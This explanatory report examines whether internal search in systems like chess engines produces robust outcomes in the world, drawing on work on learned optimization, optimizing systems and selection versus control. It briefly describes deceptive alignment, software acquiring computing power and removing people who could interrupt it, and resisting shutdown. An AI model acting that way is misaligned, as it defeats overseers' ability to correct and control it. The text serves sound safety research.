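# Internal search that fails to produce robust outcomes in the world

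## What internal search is, and what it means to steer the world

Internal search is a computation inside a system that generates candidates (moves, plans, outputs), scores them against an objective and picks a high scorer. Chess programs and route planners work this way. AI safety researchers became particularly interested in internal search after 2019, when a paper on "learned optimization" made it the defining feature of an optimizer and warned that a neural network could become one during training without anyone intending it. A rival definition, published a year later, does not depend on what happens inside the system. Under that definition, a system optimizes if things reliably end up in a small set of states despite disturbances along the way. The two definitions often classify systems the same way, but they differ on systems that search extensively and yet do not reliably bring about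 anything in the world. Those cases bear on whether search inside a model is good evidence that the model is dangerous.

Stockfish, a free chess program, is one of them. According to its developers, version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. Suppose it is playing a grandmaster on a physical board, with an assistant who moves its pieces and types in the replies, and someone tips the board over. The program's position is stored in memory, so the accident doesn't change it, and its search compares only legal chess moves. It would therefore do nothing to get the pieces back on the board, however much computing power it had.

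### The parts of a search

A game-playing program needs fairly little information to search. The University of Washington's *CSEP 573 Lecture Notes 3* (2025) define a game by its starting state, whose turn it is, the actions available in each state, a function from a state and an action to the next state, a test for whether the game is over, and a score for each way it can end. The available actions are the candidates, and the final scores are the objective. The function that gives the next state is the world model, the part of a searcher that predicts what follows from each candidate. In chess, the world model is the rules, which always give the correct position after a move. For example, a bishop that takes a knight ends up on the knight's square. But the rules contain nothing about the world outside the game, such as tables, assistants or electricity.

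Minimax is the classic way to combine these parts when there is an opponent. The Washington notes illustrate it with Pacman, who earns points for eating a pellet while a ghost tries to stop him. Pacman moves left or right, then the ghost does the same, which gives four possible endings. If Pacman goes left, the endings are worth −8 and −5 to him; if he goes right, they are worth −10 and +8. The program works back from the endings. On the left the ghost would choose −8, the smaller number, so going left is worth −8. On the right the ghost would choose −10, and Pacman would get the +8 only if the ghost made a mistake. Pacman takes the larger of the two values, −8, and goes left, away from the pellet.

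That result depends on an assumption about the ghost, which is also part of the world model. The same notes describe a variant, expectimax, that averages over the opponent's replies instead of assuming the worst one. If the program assumes the ghost is equally likely to move left or right, going left is worth −6.5 on average and going right −1, so it now heads for the pellet. The candidate moves and the scores at the endings are the same as before, so the choice changed only because the model did.

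Real games are too big to search to the end. By the notes' estimate, chess offers about 35 moves in each position and lasts about 100 moves, which gives roughly 35¹⁰⁰ lines of play, a number with 155 digits. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the answer. If one move guarantees a score of 3, and the first reply to another move limits that move to 2, the program can ignore the remaining replies because they cannot raise the second move's score. At best, this halves the exponent, so a program can search about twice as deep, which is still far short of the end of a chess game.

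So programs stop the search early and apply an evaluation function, which is a quick estimate of how good a position is. The Washington notes give one for checkers that adds two points for each king and one for each ordinary piece, and subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, which added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so Stockfish first ran a small extra search to settle any pending captures and checks.

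The remaining part of a search is the stopping rule. *Adversarial search*, a set of course notes from Brown University, gives the two usual options, a limit on depth or a limit on time. Because the time needed to search to a given depth can't be known in advance, lecture slides from the University of Basel suggest iterative deepening. The program searches to a small depth, then repeats the search a little deeper each time. When time runs out, it returns the answer from the last search it finished.

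### Monte Carlo tree search

Basic minimax searches every branch equally, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) concentrates on the branches that look promising. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace the method to 2006 work on the board game Go, where it took programs from an average amateur level to an advanced one. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position and records how many times it has tried each move and the average result. It does this by repeating four steps.

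1. Selection: the program walks down the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each position by a formula, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds at least one new position there.
3. Simulation: from the new position it plays random moves until the game ends, and records the result.
4. Backpropagation: it carries the result back up the path to the root and updates the counts and averages along the way.

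The usual formula for the selection step picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where Q is the move's average result so far, N(s) the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) the number of times the search has tried the move there, and C a constant. The first term favours moves with a good record and the second favours moves with a short one. Suppose a position has had 100 visits, 80 of them for a move that averages 0.6 and 20 for a move that averages 0.5, and that C is √2, the customary first setting. The formula gives 0.94 for the better move and 1.18 for the other, so the next visit goes to the move with the poorer record, because the search knows less about it. As visits accumulate this bonus shrinks. The program can stop after any round and return the move with the best average, and more rounds make it likelier that this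 move is the best one.

AlphaZero, built by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, replaces the random games of the simulation step with a neural network that estimates the expected result directly. The network also suggests which moves to examine. AlphaZero's input is the board position, its actions are the legal moves, and its objective is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. It searched about 80,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match. Counting positions is therefore a poor way to compare searches. The loose term "search strength" covers depth, breadth and the quality of the evaluation function, and a gain in one can make up for a large deficit in another.

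### The definition by internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer is "a property of its internal structure", however it behaves. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle well because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would. The designer was an optimizer, but the cap is not, because it runs no search. The paper says the same of most image classifiers, since training has tuned them to make few errors but they do not themselves search for anything.

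Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an optimizer. A table that listed Stockfish's reply to every possible position would play exactly the same chess as Stockfish, but it would not be an optimizer, because looking up an entry is not a search.

Hubinger and colleagues are mainly concerned with search that arises through training. Programmers wrote the search in Stockfish and the tree search in AlphaZero, but a neural network gets its algorithm from training, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps to improve a score. They call the training process the base optimizer. If the resulting network runs its own search, guided by an objective represented inside it, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined to match "meta").

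Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect such networks. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization, where one bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half, and the network will face N situations that each call for quite different behaviour. Training can use its bits on ready-made responses, which it must spread over all N situations, or on building a search that the network runs afresh in each one. If a search that contributes x bits takes f(x) bits to build, each situation receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Only the first term shrinks as N grows, so a built-in search helps more when the environment is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this is a toy model with questionable assumptions, including that a search takes about as many bits to build for a varied world as for a simple one. But chess, Go and shogi fit the pattern, since the best programs of 2019 for those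 games ran an explicit search and did not rely on learned responses alone.

The danger comes from the objective. Training selects a network by its outputs on the training data, and several different objectives can produce the same outputs there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective may be to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with blue doors and some other red object. An agent with the second objective would then competently navigate to the wrong place. Because a searcher works out new means to its objective as it runs, it may also choose extreme ones that its designers never had in mind. In the worst case the paper considers, a capable system behaves during training as if it had the right objective and pursues a different one later.

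Hubinger and colleagues single out optimizers whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world", a condition of the argument that is easy to miss. As it stands, an objective that assigns numbers to board positions does not meet this condition. In a footnote, they say they are assuming that search is enough structure to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Later writers have disagreed about how far search implies steering.

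### The definition by outcomes

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set, the target configuration set, even when something disturbs it along the way. Builders, a blueprint and a pile of materials together form one such system. If a prankster removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because if one of them is nudged, they will probably come to rest somewhere quite different.

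Flint also gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of two. It begins with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly moves the guess downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which has a minimum at the answer. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still converge on 1.414…, whereas most software would not recover from such a change. Flint counts every number the machine can represent as a possible starting point, but some of these don't lead to the right answer. From a negative guess the program goes to −1.414…, and with Flint's step size, a guess above about 22.4 makes each step overshoot further than the last. The basin therefore has edges, as Flint says elsewhere that all basins do.

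Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on the subject, had measured optimization by how unlikely the final state would be to arise by itself. Flint cares more about whether the system would still get there after an interruption, and he proposes to describe optimizing systems in three respects:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, before it stops heading for its targets. A ball rolling into a valley recovers from a push but not from a barrier across the slope. Add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, and the barrier no longer matters.
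- Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that undergoes it. With a robot moving a vase this is easy. With a tree it is impossible, although a tree grows towards its full size from a seed or even from a stump.
- Retargetability is the ease with which a tiny change would send the system to different targets. A few altered memory cells can make the robot carry the vase elsewhere, while no microscopic change to a ball will make it roll to another valley.

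Search makes a system highly retargetable. If you reverse the sign of the scores in a chess program, it will play to lose just as skillfully as it played to win.

Flint's definition is broad enough to include many things unrelated to AI. A critical review posted beneath his essay points out that bacteria optimize for infection in his sense, and that a warming climate could also count. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The criticism is fair if the definition is used to judge danger, because a system can reach a target robustly without being an agent. The definition still works as a test of whether a system steers anything at all.

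### Where the two definitions part

The bottle cap meets neither definition. It runs no search, and a water molecule that gets out shows no tendency to go back in. The other cases are classified as follows.

| System | Internal search | Outcome that survives disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | None |
| Tree | No | Full growth, even after someone cuts the trunk |
| Builders with a blueprint | Yes | The house, even after someone removes a wall |
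| Chess program | Yes | A strong position or a win, on the board only |

The chess program's entry depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Flint treats a computer running gradient descent as an optimizing system whose target states are those in which its memory contains the right answer. By that reasoning, a computer running Stockfish arguably qualifies too, since its memory comes to hold a good move from almost any position. The game as a whole also qualifies, because if the players agree to shift a pawn and somebody enters the new position, the program searches from there and will usually still beat a human. If the boundary includes the room, the tendency to win disappears. A flipped table, a dishonest assistant or a loose plug would stop the program from winning, and nothing in the program would counteract them.

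This report is concerned with robust outcomes in the world, meaning results that a system still reaches when its surroundings are disturbed or differ from those expected. A system can run an excellent search and still fail to produce such an outcome. It can fail in several ways, which correspond to different parts of the search.

- Narrow scope: the candidates, the model and the objective all refer to a closed domain, such as the positions of a board game. The chess program is a bounded searcher of this kind. It makes no mistake about the table because the table does not figure in its search.
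- Wrong model: the search is about the right part of the world but predicts it badly. A Pacman program that takes a clever ghost for a random one goes right, expecting −1 on average, and gets −10.
- Weak search: the model is correct, but the search stops too soon or looks in the wrong places. Świechowski and colleagues report that chess-like games are hard for MCTS because of "optimistic actions", moves that score well until the search comes across the reply that refutes them.
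- Own influence left out: the model treats the system as standing outside the world that it predicts. A program might search for the most accurate traffic forecast and name a road that will be empty, whereupon drivers read the forecast and fill the road. Flint refers to work by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on the trouble with assuming that an agent's thinking affects the world only through its explicit actions.
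- Search overridden inside the network: one part of a trained network finds a good move and another part determines the output. Hubinger and colleagues expect behaviour to look directed only to the degree that the search actually selects what the system does, and nothing in their definition of an optimizer fixes that degree.

A system can have several of these problems at once, and more computing power affects each differently. Searching longer may well fix a weak search, but it won't widen a narrow scope. If the model is wrong, searching longer can do harm, since a thorough search is more likely than a hasty one to find plans that look good only because the model is mistaken.

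## Conceptual arguments about a chess engine that searches only board positions

Narrow scope is easiest to study in a chess engine because other explanations for its failures are easy to rule out. We know Stockfish searches because programmers wrote its search, and its world model gets every legal move right. So if it does nothing to protect a win when something goes wrong in the room, the reason has to do with what it searches over and what information it receives.

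### Four disturbances

Suppose again that Stockfish is playing a grandmaster through an assistant. Between two moves, someone removes one of Stockfish's pawns from the position in its memory. The next search starts from the new position and returns the best move it can find there. No legal move puts the pawn back, so the program doesn't restore it, but it would probably still win. If the editor had removed its queen, it would probably lose. In practice, the chess interface usually sends Stockfish the whole game again before each search, which would undo the edit, but the search would have played no part in the repair. An edit during a search could do more damage, because Stockfish stores the position in several forms that have to agree, and changing only one of them could make it return an illegal move or crash.

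Now suppose the grandmaster's sleeve pushes the program's bishop from c4 to d3 and nobody notices. The program's memory still has the bishop on c4. If the best move in that position is to capture a pawn on f7 with the bishop, the program returns that move, although a bishop on d3 cannot reach f7. The program applies the rules of chess correctly, but to a position that is no longer on the board. Searching longer would not correct the error, because the program has no camera and its only information about the board is the moves that the assistant types in.

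If the power fails, the search stops and the program eventually loses on time. Stockfish receives the chess clock reading and uses it to set how long it searches, but it gets no information about the electricity supply and has no way to affect it.

Finally, suppose the grandmaster is short of time and a sudden noise would cause a blunder. The program can't make the noise, because its candidates are legal moves. It won't choose a move for its shock value either. Minimax assumes the best reply, so a wild sacrifice that most people would misplay gets only the score it deserves against perfect defence. (An AI agent that can type computer commands as well as chess moves is a different case, because it has candidates outside the board.)

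The last three cases have a common explanation. Let w be the complete state of the world, b(w) the position in the program's memory, and V(b(w), m) the value that the search gives to move m. The program plays the move with the highest V. If two worlds w₁ and w₂ differ but b(w₁) = b(w₂), every move has the same value in both, and the program makes the same choice. The bishop on the table, the plug and the grandmaster's nerves can change without changing b(w), so the choice cannot depend on them. This assumes that the search reaches the same depth in both worlds. A slower computer might search less deeply and choose a different move, but the program would not choose that move in order to get a faster computer.

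The power cut is the least informative of these tests. Flint notes in *The ground of optimization* that every system runs down without energy, and suggests analysing systems assuming an outside source keeps supplying it. A robot that moves vases also stops in a power cut. Whether a system does anything to prevent the cut matters more. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) compares a computer that solves mathematical problems very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may well be the better solver. Stockfish is like the first computer, and making it better at chess would not by itself turn it into the second.

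### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, divides what people call optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can try any option in its search space, gets direct feedback on how good that option is, and is judged only by its final output. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that tries candidate solutions one after another and gradually finds better ones. A bad candidate wastes time but doesn't make the other candidates worse.

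A control process has to act as it goes along. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses sensors to steer, and it flies only one path. Each turn affects which turns are possible later, and by the time the missile has full feedback on the flight, it is too late to change anything.

This makes control harder to measure than selection. In selection, the options and their scores are given, so one can compare the output with an option picked at random. If a chess program's search narrows 35 legal moves to the one it rates highest, that is about five bits of selection. To measure control, one has to decide what would have happened otherwise. A chess program's record in real games could be compared with that of a program that moves at random or an average club player, and the two comparisons would give very different figures. The controller may not represent an objective at all, in which case the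 person measuring it has to supply one.

A chess program belongs in both clusters, selection and control. Over a whole game it is a controller, because every move counts and it can't take one back. On each turn it runs a selection process, evaluating many moves before it plays one. Demski calls this a common pattern and says putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a very powerful one. But he doesn't think a controller needs a search to be agent-like. A plant pursues complicated ends in a complicated environment without one. A guided missile might track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from formulas, so it would have no objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

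The same program can therefore be a good selector, picking high-value options within its world model, but a bad controller, failing in the real environment. Demski compares confusing the two to confusing a map with the territory. "The search can only do as well as its model can tell it", he writes, but the action is ultimately judged by its true consequences. When the sleeve moves the bishop, the program becomes a worse controller but remains as good a selector as before, so a developer who tested it only on stored positions would see no change.

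Demski is unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same system, and suggests looking at game-playing programs both ways. In a comment on the essay, one of Hubinger's co-authors agrees and explains why their paper concentrated on search. Given a very unfamiliar input, a searcher will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller without a search seems more likely to stop working. The commenter has "fairly low confidence" in this argument. Stockfish supports it for unfamiliar inputs, since it plays very well from legal positions that no human game has ever reached. But a disturbance in the room may not change the input at all, in which case this flexibility doesn't help.

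### Whether a stronger search could begin to steer

Skalse, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, distinguishes solving an optimization problem from optimizing one's environment, and argues that neither implies the other. His example of the first is a linear-programming solver, which finds the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. If you connected its output to the controls of a simulated world, you would have no reason to expect the world to move in any particular direction. His example of the second is a simple reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought. It learns to push its environment towards reward, although it runs no optimization algorithm internally.

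Skalse thinks some well-known arguments about AI risk conflate internal search with acting on the world. He quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about software that people use only as a tool. Bostrom writes that if the software is sophisticated enough to plan its own search, it might come up with a plan that begins by acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Skalse accepts that powerful software would probably optimize its own computation, but sees no explanation of why this would lead it to act on the world.

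Chess programs already manage their own searches. Demski remarks that any good search has to be a kind of controller, because each evaluation uses processing power and the search has to find its target quickly. MCTS decides which position to visit next, and Stockfish decides which moves to examine first and when to stop. The options for these decisions are also narrow. MCTS can choose which branch of the tree to search first, but buying a faster computer is not among its options.

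Readers of Skalse's post describe two ways a system that only searches internally might come to act on the world. The first is through training. A search would not generally rewrite itself to do this, but gradient descent can alter it from outside, and might produce a mere problem-solver early in training and a system that steers its environment later. The second is through a search over arbitrary programs. Suppose a powerful system looks for the program that will give it an answer soonest. One candidate might make the hardware emit radio signals, get into a nearby network and obtain more computers. If the system can predict that this will be faster, it will choose that program to solve its original problem.

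Neither possibility applies to Stockfish during a game, because it isn't in training and doesn't search over programs. But the second possibility shows that Bostrom's argument requires two things that stronger search doesn't add: a set of candidates that includes actions with effects outside the computer, and a world model that predicts those effects.

### Whether every search is an optimizing system

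Skalse's linear-program solver is hard to reconcile with the view that a search always optimizes something in the world. A reviewer of Demski's essay defended a similar view. The reviewer prefers the terms "internal optimization" for search and "external optimization" for Flint's optimizing systems, and holds that the first is a subset of the second. On this view, any system that searches also steers, though a system can steer without searching.

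Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a search always takes place within a world model, and that a system whose model doesn't match the world may search for good plans without optimizing anything in its environment. The reviewer answered that the subset claim holds if the search converges, because the program then reliably pushes its own variables towards a solution. The commenter accepted this but described it as redrawing the boundary of the system.

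Some searches do correct their own variables in this way. Suppose MCTS has tried a move 20 times, with an average result of 0.5, and someone overwrites the average with 0.9. The inflated average leads MCTS to try the move more, and if the next 180 results also average 0.5, the recorded average falls to (20 × 0.9 + 180 × 0.5)/200 = 0.54. But if someone overwrites an alpha-beta search's best score so far with an impossibly high one, the search will reject all the remaining moves as worse, and the mistake will last until a new search begins. So the subset claim is doubtful for some searches even when the boundary goes around the computer's memory.

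The second commenter also mentioned solvers that don't work by repeated improvement. For example, a program can minimize (x − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solving to get x = 3. It has no running guess that could start far from the answer and move towards it, so it doesn't fit Flint's definition well. But it also doesn't compare candidates, so it isn't a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. This makes it a weaker counterexample than a search with a wrong model.

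Flint's program for the square root of two shows how much the boundary matters. The slope of (x² − 2)² is 4x(x² − 2), and each step subtracts a thousandth of that slope from the guess x. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. If someone then overwrites the guess with 5, the slope is 460 and the next guess is 4.54, which is closer to the root. Near the root, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so the error halves roughly every 43 steps.

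If the system is the variable that holds the guess, it is an optimizing system, since the guess returns to 1.414… after a disturbance. If the system is the whole computer, it still qualifies, but it can survive only a small fraction of the possible disturbances. Flint says that it is robust only to changes in the guess. If someone changes the 2 in the formula to a 3, the program will converge on 1.732… instead, and if someone unplugs the computer, the program will stop.

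Suppose the system also includes a carpenter who is making a square tabletop. The carpenter believes that its sides are one metre long, and cuts a diagonal brace to the length in metres that the program prints. If the sides are really 1.1 metres, the brace will be about 14 centimetres too short. The program still reaches its target just as reliably, but nothing in it tends to make the brace fit. The larger system would be robust if the carpenter measured the gap and cut another brace, but the carpenter would then be correcting the error.

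Stockfish is like the program, since it reliably finds a good move for the stored position, but that move may not be good on the physical board. The reviewer suggested that the relevant test may be whether the target states constrain anything outside the system. If so, the two commenters hardly disagree, and a search can pass or fail depending on what it is connected to.

A reader of Skalse's post made a more radical objection. A computer is a physical object, so every search changes some part of the world, and people draw the line between the computer's inside and outside for convenience. On this view, a solver that seems confined to its problem is really steering a narrow slice of the world, and it could do more if the barriers around it failed. Every search does have physical effects, and running Stockfish warms the room. But as another reader replied, causing changes in the surroundings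 is different from systematically bringing about a particular state of them. Stockfish produces heat whether or not the heat helps it win, and it would not produce more to compensate if someone opened a window. Side effects can be harmful and worth guarding against, but they don't show that the search is aiming at them.

### Search as the criterion

Hubinger defended the search criterion in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said that once a model searches a large space of possibilities and selects by some criterion, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into meeting it. It therefore matters a great deal whether we like the criterion.

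A wrong objective can make a chess engine fail even if it searches only board positions. If a programmer's mistake made Stockfish value each of its own pawns more highly than a queen, it would protect its pawns skillfully and lose games in ways that a weaker program would not. One reply to Skalse makes the same point about trained models, arguing that a wrong objective is a risk even if the search doesn't steer anything beyond its problem. The reply adds that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue another objective later, probably does require a system that acts on its environment. The faulty Stockfish could not deceive its developers on purpose, because its search includes neither them nor the testing process.

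Hubinger's other reason is that predicting how a network will behave after training requires reasoning about its internals. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that behaviour might be easier to reason about, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and researchers understand little about networks' internals. Hubinger agreed that they understand little, but said that a network with an internal objective and one with a collection of rules of thumb can behave identically in training and very differently later. To estimate which one training will produce, researchers have to know what each looks like inside and which is simpler for training to find.

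Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, has questioned how well a system's internal objective predicts its behaviour. A trained game-playing network may act as if it were maximizing its score without doing any search, even in new situations. Conversely, an agent may use Monte Carlo tree search with a learned world model. Its search has a definite objective, but that objective may predict little about its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where the learned model may not make sense. Everitt therefore wants discussions of misaligned objectives to include systems that don't search.

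One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that if you know about the internal evaluation, you can at least expect failures where it doesn't connect to the rest of the system as it should. The moved bishop supports this reply. Someone who had watched Stockfish win a thousand undisturbed games might conclude that it robustly wins games, but a reader of its code would know that it cannot detect a change on the table. To make that prediction, though, the reader has to find out what the search takes as input and what its candidates are, not merely that the program contains a search.

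It may be hard to tell whether a neural network searches at all. Richard Ngo, another researcher, has argued that it isn't obvious what "doing internal search" means for a model that training has built up in small steps. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, written in a training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of a grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably has no time to work through a tree of variations and relies on intuitions formed over years of doing so. It says that networks probably contain similar mixtures of rules of thumb and fragments of search, so whether a model searches may be a matter of degree. It recommends asking instead whether a model can make the kind of long-term plans that could lead to a catastrophe. Stockfish is harmless by that standard, even though its search is about as clear as that of any program in existence.

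### Outcomes and learning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, prefers to start from outcomes. In a comment on Flint's essay, he proposes that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment produces an optimizing system for the desired result. How well it solves the task depends on how quickly the system reaches that result and how much disturbance it can withstand. Shah considers it an advantage that this account gives no special place to "search" or the internal objective. The more tasks a system can solve, and the more robustly, the more likely it could also resist someone's attempt to switch it off.

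Shah sees a problem with his own definition, which would count an accounting program as an optimizing AI because the program and a person together form an optimizing system for correct accounts. He suggests requiring that the result also survive changes in what the people do. This stricter test works well for the chess engine. Stockfish and a faithful assistant make the room a system that tends towards a win, but that tendency disappears if the assistant goes home or starts entering different moves, so Stockfish fails the test. A robot that used the same search but could see the board and move its own pieces would pass more often.

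The weakness of this approach, as Hubinger identified, is that nobody can try every disturbance, so a system that passes all the trials may behave differently in an untried situation. For Stockfish, the equation for its choice of move solves this problem because it covers every change that doesn't alter the stored position. That equation could be written only because the program's code is open to inspection.

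In her review, Vanessa Kosoy criticizes Flint's definition for leaving out learning. She defines agency as optimization plus learning, and challenges Flint's claim that some AI systems are optimizing systems without being agents, because his example is a tree rather than an AI system.

A chess engine is arguably the missing example of a system that searches internally but doesn't produce robust outcomes in the world. Within the game, it steers a huge variety of positions towards a win, but only under fixed rules and with full information about where the pieces are. If the players agree that a stalemate counts as a win for the side that delivers it, Stockfish will still score stalemates as draws and avoid them when it is ahead, however many games it loses as a result. AlphaZero's training process would adapt if its programmers changed the rules in the simulator, since it learned chess, shogi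 and Go from their rules alone, but the trained chess player would not adapt.

Kosoy warns that agency can arise in systems that nobody designed to be agents, and that this may be hard to avoid in very powerful ones. The equation for Stockfish's choice rules this out only because b contains nothing but a chess position. If b were a stream of camera images or text, tables, plugs and opponents could all affect it, and a system learning from the stream might come to predict them. Its choices could then depend on them, and if its actions also reached beyond the board, the argument that Stockfish is safe would no longer apply.

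## Mathematical results on how depth, breadth and evaluation quality affect search

Stockfish's search covers only chess positions, not the room the program runs in, and a stronger search would not change that. Within the game, a stronger search usually helps, whether the program looks further ahead (depth), considers more moves at each turn (breadth) or has a better evaluation function. In some games, however, more search leads to worse moves.

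### What depth and breadth cost

Game programmers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one turn by one player. If every position offers b moves, a plain minimax search to a depth of d plies evaluates bᵈ final positions. With 35 moves per position and a depth of four plies, that is 35⁴, or 1,500,625 positions.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with far fewer evaluations if the program examines the best moves first. For an even depth, the minimum number of evaluations is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which is 2,449 in this example. To show that a move guarantees a certain score, the program needs only one good move of its own at each turn, but has to check all 35 replies. Over four plies, that is 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions. To show that no other move guarantees more, it needs one good reply to each of its own moves, which is another 1,225. One line of play belongs to both groups, so the total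 is 2,449.

In practice a program can't always examine the best move first, since finding that move is the purpose of the search. Bruce Abramson's survey *Control Strategies for Two-Player Games* (1989) reports that pruning increases search depth by only about 25% on average, compared with a doubling at best. The average also depends on the game. *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025) derives formulas for a class of artificial games, showing that the amount of computation depends on the distribution of final scores as well as on b and d.

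Search time grows exponentially with depth, so faster hardware adds little depth. A computer 100 times faster can search only about 1.3 plies deeper with plain minimax, or 2.6 plies deeper with perfect pruning.

A program can also search deeper by considering fewer moves at each turn. If it considers only five, it can search eight plies by evaluating 390,625 positions, about a quarter of what a plain four-ply search of all 35 moves needs. But it may discard the right move. Abramson describes an early match between a selective program, Kotok-McCarthy, and ITEP, which searched every move. ITEP drew both games when it searched three plies and won both when it searched five. Because Kotok-McCarthy chose badly which moves to drop, Abramson concludes only that selective search is hard to do well, not that it is inferior.

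The best balance of depth and breadth varies from game to game. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) compared search algorithms on 22 games, using evaluation functions learned by self-play. With ten seconds a move, Cohen-Solal's own algorithm, which keeps extending whichever line currently looks best, did best on 17 games. An alpha-beta search that considered only a fixed number of moves in each position did best on the other five.

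### How a good evaluation function replaces depth

*Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) explains that an evaluation function improves play to the extent that it approximates the value a complete search would give. If the approximation is perfect, the program needs to search only one ply ahead. It evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score.

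The game of Nim shows how much a good evaluation function can reduce search. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone loses. With 20 stones, there are 121,415 ways the game can go, and a plain search would examine all of them. The player to move is losing exactly when the number of stones leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. A program that uses this rule as its evaluation function only needs to check the three positions it can move to, which have 19, 18 and 17 stones. It takes three stones, leaving 17, and plays perfectly from then on.

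A program can also choose good moves with an inexact evaluation function. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a family of artificial games in which every mistake sets the player back by the same fixed amount. Random play after a good first move loses as much ground on average as random play after a bad one, so the initial difference between the two moves remains at the end. A program that looks one ply ahead, plays enough random games from each resulting position and compares the average results will almost always choose the right move, however long the game is.

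Chess has no known rule as simple as the one for Nim. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, says that in most board games an evaluation function plays poorly without search, and search plays poorly without an evaluation function. Programmers can sometimes measure the value of one in terms of the other. Abramson reports that in an experiment on kalah, a game of sowing seeds into pits, a program gave a bonus to positions with several good continuations instead of scoring them by the best one alone. The improvement was about equal to searching one ply deeper.

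### The horizon effect

Stopping a search early can cause mistakes that a slightly longer search would avoid. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) called this the horizon effect and attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. The program ignores any loss just beyond its last ply, so it may waste material to delay a loss past that point.

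*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) explains a position from Berliner's doctoral thesis. A pawn is attacking White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black will then trap it by advancing another pawn to c4. Any human player can see that the bishop is lost, but a program that looks three plies ahead and then considers only captures misjudges the position.

1. It tries retreating the bishop at once. Black's pawn advance is within the three plies, and the search of captures shows that the bishop is lost.
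2. It tries pushing a pawn to e5 first. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop to b3. That uses up the three plies.
3. It checks for captures. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, and the program doesn't consider the advance to c4 because that move captures nothing.
4. It scores the second line as the loss of one pawn, which is better than losing a bishop worth about three, so it plays the pawn to e5.

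On the next turn the bishop is still doomed, and the program finds that it can delay the loss again by giving up a rook for a less valuable piece.

Abramson notes that extending the search at critical positions moves the horizon without removing it. But moving it far enough fixes any particular case. Friedel gives another position, in which Black could win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s lost four pawns trying to save the rook and only drew. Friedel tried to recreate the mistake with a modern engine running in a web browser, but the engine still won when he cut its time to a thousandth of a second per move.

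### Minimax pathology

In some games, searching deeper makes decisions worse even though the program models the rules perfectly. Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered this independently around 1980, and researchers call it minimax pathology or look-ahead pathology. It happens because minimax takes the highest or lowest of several estimates, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

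Suppose every position is either won or lost, and an evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at random. A program with two possible moves evaluates the position after each and counts its current position as won if at least one move appears to win. Its chance of being wrong depends on whether each move actually wins.

| True value of the two moves | How the program goes wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
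| Both lose | It mistakes at least one for a win: 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
| One wins, one loses | It misjudges the winning move and gets the losing one right: 0.1 × 0.9 | 9% |
| Both win | It misjudges both: 0.1² | 1% |

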